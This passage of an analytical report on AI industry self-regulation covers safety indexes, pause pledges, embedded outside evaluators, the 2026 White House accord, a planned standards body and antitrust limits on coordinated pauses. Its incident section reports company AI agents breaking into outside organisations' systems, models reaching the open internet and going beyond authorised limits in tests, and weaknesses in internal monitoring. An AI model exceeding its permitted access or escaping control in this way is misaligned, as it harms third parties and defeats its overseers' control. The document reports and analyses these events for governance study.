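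Outside experts give the grades, but the institute decides what they grade, so its aims affect the index. One of the six areas is existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that far surpasses people. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in this area in the December 2025 edition. A company that thinks such AI is remote will have no plan and will score badly, whatever precautions it takes with its current models. Only five of the eight companies in that edition answered the institute's survey, so the experts knew more about some companies than others. eWeek adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

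Anthropic also came first in SaferAI's study of frameworks and in The Midas Project's grades after the Paris summit. This makes its lead more credible, but all three assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, and Anthropic publishes a great deal. The order of the companies below it depends on the criteria. Meta ranked just below Google DeepMind in the July 2026 index but above it in SaferAI's study.

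### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? Yes. Anthropic promised to pause in 2023, before the Seoul commitments and before any law required a safety framework. It also wrote the exceptions itself, and no government had asked for them.

2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, so every other developer is outside it. The index suggests large differences in safety practice between the leaders and companies such as xAI or Mistral. Among the leaders the differences are smaller, and their pause commitments weakened together.

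3. Whose wording did the others copy? Anthropic's exception covers competitors without "equivalent" measures and OpenAI's covers those without "comparable safeguards". The resemblance fits imitation but does not prove it. As of March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way that Anthropic's new reports do.

4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? Anthropic kept its filters against weapons misuse at what it considered a reasonable cost. It withdrew the general pledge to pause before any competitor had put the pledge to the test, so the prospect of a high cost was enough. The pauses of summer 2026 came later, in response to accidents.

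5. What happens when the pressure ends? Anthropic had counted on governments to take over the hardest precautions, and it gave their loss of interest as a reason for promising less. Part of the old promise survives in Europe, where Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, must still judge a model's risks acceptable before releasing it.

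## Pauses and outside evaluators after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI later discovered that their own agents were breaking into other organisations' computer systems. By late September, OpenAI had paused training twice, and both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work among their staff. No law specifically required the pauses or the promises.

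### Outside testing before 2026

The UK and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI models in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff. Neither could require developers to provide models for testing, so both relied on voluntary agreements. The paper also reports a concern that this closeness to industry, though productive, might make the institutes less impartial.

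Developers got expert help in return. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that does online tasks for its user. The institute later tested the released version and found two serious security flaws that OpenAI had not known about.

METR, the non-profit that helped Anthropic write the first safety framework, did similar work privately. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop safety tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR published its first evaluation, of GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It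 has also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement, which it could do because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

Outside evaluators mostly had access to the model and saw little of the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions and the final release candidate. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that some evaluators could also read a model's reasoning or test a version with fewer safeguards. The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, and the evaluators' own work on them, as confidential.

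OpenAI said it allowed this testing mainly because outsiders can catch what its own staff miss and because their involvement builds trust. Under the terms, OpenAI chose the evaluators, decided what they saw and could stop them publishing, so it probably risked little embarrassment. It could still tell customers and governments that independent experts had tested the model, which gave it the kind of legitimacy that Meyer and Rowan describe.

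OpenAI says that these assessments have shaped its decisions about releases, but it gives no example of a release it delayed or cancelled. In one case, outside reviewers persuaded it to change how it estimated the worst misuse of a model whose weights it planned to publish. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision. The interview appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

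Outside evaluators were already gaining more access before the summer of 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the dangers of automated AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to be very informative about the overall risk. METR was able to publish this criticism before any company had promised evaluators employee-like access. But the review came out more than two months after the report, so it could influence only later decisions.

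### The incidents and the responses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's models carried out three intrusions that summer, all during tests. OpenAI (2026) revealed in August that models had also gone beyond the intended limits in tests at two of its outside partners, so independent testing had also caused accidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

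| Date in 2026 | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Stopped internal uses of its most advanced models that could run code or reach the internet, then restored them case by case |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Disclosed the three intrusions |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Announced that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
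| 12 September | Anthropic | Chief executive Dario Amodei promised evaluators access like that of its internal risk teams |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Sam Altman made a matching promise |
| By 15 September | Meta | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was needed; said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access |
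| 28 September | OpenAI | Press reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | All five | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes outside evaluation |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumed training |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announced that six METR staff had begun work inside the company |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Named four outside assessors |

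The August pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on models that OpenAI planned to release. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI restricted internet access and had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems so it could fix the weaknesses they found.

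OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Outsiders had no independent evidence that the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

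### Why the developers acted

Fear of another accident best explains the pauses. OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, repaired the systems involved and started again. The company admitted that this caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. In the cost model above, a company takes more precautions when it realises that accidents are more likely, or would cost it more, than it had assumed, and OpenAI's managers probably realised both after the break-in.

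OpenAI's safety framework may also have contributed. By August the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company tightened its controls before it was sure, as a safety framework should ensure. But the evidence came just after the break-in, so we can't tell whether the framework alone would have been enough.

Both pauses were much easier for OpenAI to accept than the open-ended one Anthropic had once promised. OpenAI decided when they would end, and a company that stops for two weeks loses little ground to competitors. Pausing also protects the company, which would bear much of the blame for a second break-in. Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger sacrifice. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal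 tests. This is the clearest case so far of a test result stopping a release, although OpenAI ran the tests itself.

The evaluator pledges are easier to explain as copying than the pauses are. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow the progress of AI models, starting by placing evaluators inside companies. Altman promised evaluators employee-like access the same day, which left hardly any time to work out what outsiders would be allowed to see. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, recalls watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access even after that promise. He remembers asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", but nobody had a good answer.

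The role of staff pressure is harder to establish. An employees' letter of 28 July came more than six weeks before the pledges, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned shortly before Amodei's essay, warning that the leading developers were racing towards systems they might not be able to control. Both companies depend on researchers whom competitors would gladly hire. But OpenAI then dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the break-in, apparently over how they had shared information with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a company acting mainly to satisfy its safety staff would have had good reason to avoid them.

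Legal pressure was also building. The European AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, California's attorney general opened his investigation the same month, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining the whole industry by early October. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that state attorneys general had already obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured, and argues that these covered the kinds of decisions that led to the break-in. California sued on the day OpenAI named its four assessors, but one of them had announced its agreement three days earlier, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted the agreements.

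The prospect of new rules gave OpenAI another reason to act. In September its head of global affairs, Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two California bills on private assessors and auditors. A company that expects compulsory assessment can gain by trying it early on its own terms. OpenAI says it published its arrangements partly to advance discussion about norms for such assessments, which nobody has yet standardised. Oliver would call this manipulation, although it could still produce a good standard.

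The five companies responded differently. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had caused the known accidents, stopped some of their work and promised outsiders unusually deep, employee-like access. Meta delayed one model for its own reasons and rejected a general slowdown. Google and xAI joined the accord, a looser commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These differences fit better with each company reacting to its own accidents than with expected legal action being the main cause, because an industry-wide federal inquiry should have moved all five in a similar direction. However, OpenAI and Anthropic also faced more pointed questions from regulators.

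### Evaluators inside the companies

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed why evaluators wanted more access. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher initially had only two days at OpenAI, and six in total after later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

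Anthropic has come much closer to its pledge than OpenAI. It gave the six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication, so the evaluators seem to have negotiated more freedom to publish.

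The team cannot see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Anthropic fears leaks because METR also works with its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic therefore keeps the team's work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with it on other projects. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

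Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement as a way to be accountable without publishing information that attackers or competitors could use. The company compares it to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation, considers the difference fundamental. Examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close, while evaluators at Anthropic can only investigate and report. Hill says evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore them. She adds that even bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and that after a crisis critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

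OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or what happens inside them. The table compares their work with that of Anthropic's evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model design, customer data or legal advice |
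| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests and whether models behave as intended | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff it can talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run | One run only; a second study still needs an agreed scope |
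| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can limit a report without vetoing it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, without revealing what it heard.

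Critics doubt that any of this amounts to what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House accord but omits Altman's stronger promise. This criticism seems right, because a study of one training run may uncover a dangerous model, but someone with an employee's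 access could also ask why managers approved the run.

Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with whom they have other significant business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is a better test of the programme because it refuses payment. By 5 November it had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had been reviewing such reports since 2025, so these reviews do not show what the new access adds.

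By early December 2026, evaluators were working inside Anthropic, while OpenAI had signed agreements for short pilots, with Apollo's due to run into 2027. OpenAI's September pause had ended two months earlier.

### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? Outside testing did, since METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. The European Code already required its signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, when Amodei and Altman made their promises, but neither the Code nor any other law required employee-like access. The pauses were also the companies' own decisions, though regulators were by then watching closely.

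2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? There was no common rule until the accord of 29 September. Before then, the companies that had caused the known accidents did much more than the others, with Meta's delayed model as a partial exception. This suggests that having an accident changes a company's behaviour more than watching a competitor have one.

3. Whose wording did the others copy? Altman adopted the idea of employee-like access on the day Amodei proposed it. Two months later OpenAI's staff were describing what they offered as "deep access", a phrase that commits the company to much less. METR is trying to turn the original idea into a standard. In October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and the timely publication of findings, and disclose any limits on access.

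4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? OpenAI accepted weeks of delay, more expensive monitoring and apparently the loss of a planned release. These are real costs, and no regulator imposed them. Outside evaluation has not faced the same test, because no evaluator can stop a release and no public case shows a company cancelling one on an evaluator's advice.

5. What happens when the pressure ends? It had not ended by December, with a lawsuit in California and a likely formal inquiry in Brussels. The first evidence should come in 2027, when OpenAI's pilots expire. OpenAI and Transluce already intend to run a longer assessment with broader access early that year, but they have not promised a permanent arrangement.

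## The planned industry standards body and the autumn 2026 pledges

In 2026 each developer decided for itself whether to pause and how much to show its evaluators. That autumn the largest developers also tried to make rules together, first by planning a standards body and then by signing an accord at the White House. Their existing industry body had no real power over them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

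Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the month of the first White House promises. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they said it would improve tests and benchmarks and build a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. They also planned an advisory board to guide its priorities, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. When Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, the Forum described information sharing as central to its work. Members share what they have learned about how their models might endanger the public and how to measure and reduce that danger.

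The Forum publishes guidance, but it doesn't inspect its members or fine those that ignore its advice. Meta refused to sign the European Code of Practice and remained a member. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could at least threaten members with expulsion.

A standards body that cannot impose penalties can still make safety cheaper. In the worked example above, a company acting alone values the safety step at $30 million, so it will not pay $50 million for it. If shared test methods cut the cost to $25 million, every company would have reason to take the step even without the threat of penalties. But this works only for costs that sharing can reduce. Better technical reports from the Forum would not reduce the number of customers a company loses when it delays a release while a rival sells.

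### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a stronger proposal, calling for the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. Most of the money for its expert staff and computing power would come from the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's 12 September essay calling for a slower pace, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay.

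The companies first wanted federal oversight of the new body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body at the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

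According to the reports that Stan summarises, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Hassabis described a larger role, in which his organisation would have run the tests itself. A body that only writes standards leaves testing to the developers and whomever they hire. Certifying auditors could still be useful, because developers will need auditors to comply with Illinois's law.

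The authority had not publicly launched by early December, and its founders had not explained how enforcement would work. They had also not won over the rest of the industry. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to those companies writing them.

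### What makes FINRA binding

FINRA is private, but federal law gives it most of its force.

| Feature | FINRA | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join | No law requires anyone to join |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion of firms; bans on individuals | Not set out |
| Supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules, inspects it and hears appeals | None in the current plan |
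| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Mostly industry money, if it follows Hassabis's proposal |

Compulsory membership matters most because it makes the penalties enforceable. A brokerage firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, so it pays its fines. A company that can leave a voluntary body will never accept a penalty larger than what it would lose by leaving. In the worked example, skipping the safety step saves a company $20 million, so the threat of expulsion could keep it to the standard only if membership were worth at least that much.

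Membership could become that valuable even without a law. Banks might buy only from developers whose auditors the authority had certified, or insurers might charge other developers more. A state could also accept the authority's certificates as proof of an auditor's competence, which would give a private standard some government backing. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, was effective partly because it could report a plant to a regulator that could close it. The AI companies lost their nearest equivalent when the executive order stalled.

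SEC supervision also protects smaller brokerage firms, because a rule favored by FINRA's largest members would still need public notice and SEC approval. The current plan gives no outside agency the power to overrule Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, days after news of the independent plan broke, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers of checks and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists.

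| Layer | What each company promised | Existing practice | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Safety frameworks already covered much of the monitoring | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Uneven; governance scores in SaferAI's study were low | 31 December 2026 |
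| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess the controls | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI; the European Code requires outside testing, with exceptions | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To receive the reports and make sure that staff fix the faults | Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust already received some risk reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

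The promise about computer systems responds to the summer's accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a similar one that Meta disclosed. The rest closely resembles the way listed American companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. Managers know this arrangement well, and some of the signatories could extend their existing committees' work to AI.

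Financial auditors, however, have detailed accounting rules to check against and a public board that inspects their work, while AI auditors have neither. The companies are to hire AI auditors a month before the minimum internal standards are due, and each company may pay someone to confirm that it follows rules it wrote itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the auditing provision a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' firms sell audits and would probably gain from accreditation rules. Their point still holds, because a developer that can choose between a two-week review and a six-month one has an obvious reason to choose the shorter one.

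Under the accord, companies pledge to fix faults but not to hold back a model until they have done so. In that respect it is weaker than Anthropic's original policy or the Seoul commitments. It improves on the 2023 promises by specifying who inside a company must receive bad news, and it now has deadlines that outsiders can check. It also brought in xAI and committed Meta, which had rejected the European Code, to outside assessment.

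The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord as a US decision to continue with self-regulation. The administration had declined to supervise a standards body. Within a week of that becoming known, it encouraged mostly the same companies to write standards together.

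### Who joined what

A further set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, came from Britain. King Charles began discussing them with technology executives in September and hosted their launch on 4 December. One principle states that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the industry-backed principles are not meant to shape future regulation. In the table, a company counts as taking part if one of its executives attended the launch, which is a weaker sign of commitment than a signature.

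| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the authority | White House accord | Dumfries House launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | Attended |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Signed | Attended |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | Attended |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Attended |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Attended |
| Meta | Yes | No; its chief executive reportedly opposed it | Signed | Not reported |
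| Nvidia | No | No | Signed | Attended |
| xAI | No | No | Signed | Not reported |

Only the three companies behind the authority appear in every column. Meta's Zuckerberg accepted an auditor that Meta would choose but reportedly opposed a body that its competitors would run. Microsoft helped found the Forum but has no reported part in the authority.

The Dumfries House principles add the least of the four to what companies already do. A share of responsibility "proportionate" to foreseeable harm could mean almost anything until a court or contract specifies the share. The authority could add the most if it publishes a test strict enough that a member could fail it.

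### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei's September essay called on companies to coordinate the pace of AI development, but doing so would be legally risky under US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms (the "rule of reason"). They condemn a few kinds whatever the justification ("per se"), and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreed pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be promising each other not to develop or sell products.

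The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, a court could condemn it outright. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market.

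For a pause to work, companies need firm commitments, notice of failures, ways to check compliance and consequences for cheating. These features also make the pause easier to prosecute, because a plaintiff could use each one as evidence of an agreement. A lawyer trying to keep a client out of court might therefore advise against the monitoring that sustains cooperation in the repeated game described earlier.

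Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits from US states. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such fears could deter even clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing.

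The AI companies' second plan for the authority has no federal oversight, so the companies lose a possible defense against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), a case from FINRA's history, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates the exchange had fixed, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The companies might have made a similar argument under their first plan, although an executive order is a weaker basis than a statute.

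US competition authorities have not settled the matter. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. The agencies could use the guidance to explain when they would weigh a pause under the rule of reason, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

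Amodei has since asked for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. Felstead takes the legal risk seriously but also opposes any general exemption, and wants a narrow one with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. A broad waiver would be hard to justify because none of the precautions developers took in 2026 needed one. OpenAI paused alone, and Anthropic let evaluators in without asking its competitors' permission.

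The accord changes little here. Trump signed it, but Congress did not enact it, and a promise to meet regularly does not give the companies immunity for what they agree at the meetings. Federal officials would find it awkward to prosecute the companies over meetings that the president had encouraged, but a state attorney general might not. The companies can probably compare test methods with little legal risk. Agreeing on release dates, or on the limits to model intelligence that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November, would be much riskier.

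The simplest solution is a law that requires the pause, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction the same day in a second essay, summarised in *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report. He suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

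### Whether the large developers are shutting out the small

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He says large developers can absorb fixed costs such as audits, particularly if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that adapt many small models cannot. A hypothetical audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% from one that earns $100 million.

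Sacks had earlier objected to any regulatory agency for AI, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. According to Fortune, he wrote on X that such an agency would create long queues for testing and handicap the United States against China. The magazine's writer sided with Amodei, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, but conceded that California's law had made this less true.

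Who bears the burden of a law depends largely on the threshold it sets. Sacks says that Anthropic's lobbyists want to regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that agrees with him. The article puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Sacks adds that a start-up adapting an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) of that size would "presumably" inherit every duty.

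If Sacks is right about the threshold, his complaint has support from the chairs of the European Code, who criticised the same figure in EU law and have no interest in protecting American start-ups. But the three US state laws avoid the problem by setting a higher training threshold and a revenue limit. A federal law with those limits would exempt most of the companies that Amodei is supposedly trying to crush, while Anthropic would bear the costs of complying.

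Exempting small companies based on revenue alone would leave out dangerous models whose developers earn little. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Critics also point to Anthropic's commercial position, though they disagree about what it is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The OhmyNews article argues that Amodei wanted everyone to slow down in November because Google's Gemini 4 was overtaking Claude. A leader and a laggard can both gain from a slowdown, so critics can allege a commercial motive whatever Anthropic's position, and the allegation is poor evidence about the rule's merits. Karpf's underlying question, whether the industry should police itself at all, does not depend on Amodei's sincerity.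 Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Zvi Mowshowitz supports these positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that the audits and risk reports would constrain a developer determined to game them.

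His doubt suggests a more likely kind of capture than the one Sacks fears. Large developers would benefit most from rules that require a lot of paperwork but cause little delay, since they can afford compliance staff but don't want to lose weeks. Such rules would burden small competitors without making anyone much safer. The planned authority could easily produce them if its three founders write the standards and nobody else can vote. Gomez's complaint is therefore stronger against the private body than Sacks's is against a law with a sensible threshold.

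### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? Internal testing and some outside evaluation came before the accord. The authority would be following governments on two of its three reported subjects, because European and state law had already set deadlines for incident reports and Illinois had already required auditors.

2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? It is too early to tell, but Amazon and Microsoft offer a useful comparison. Neither signed the accord. If both have an outside auditor and a board committee for AI safety by early 2027 anyway, the accord probably added little.

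3. Whose wording did the others copy? The authority's founders borrowed from financial regulation, and the accord's four layers look like corporate accounting. Amodei describes another way in which practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz points out that recruits may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

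4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? Nobody has tested the accord or the authority. Hiring an auditor costs a large developer almost nothing compared with a late release. Anthropic did accept delay in the autumn, when it pushed back its release schedule and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, but neither the accord nor any standards body had asked it to.

5. What happens when the pressure ends? The accord rests on the attention of a president who otherwise opposes new AI rules, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. A company that misses them faces no penalty. The authority's founders have stayed with their plan since federal support fell through, which suggests that they want a standard for their own reasons, or expect a stricter one from the next Congress.

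## Chinese developers and the Chinese state

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a government assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The rule took effect a month before Anthropic published the first safety framework. If developers are careful because of governments, Chinese developers should be careful about what their government cares about, and perhaps about little else.

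### One chatbot from filing to release

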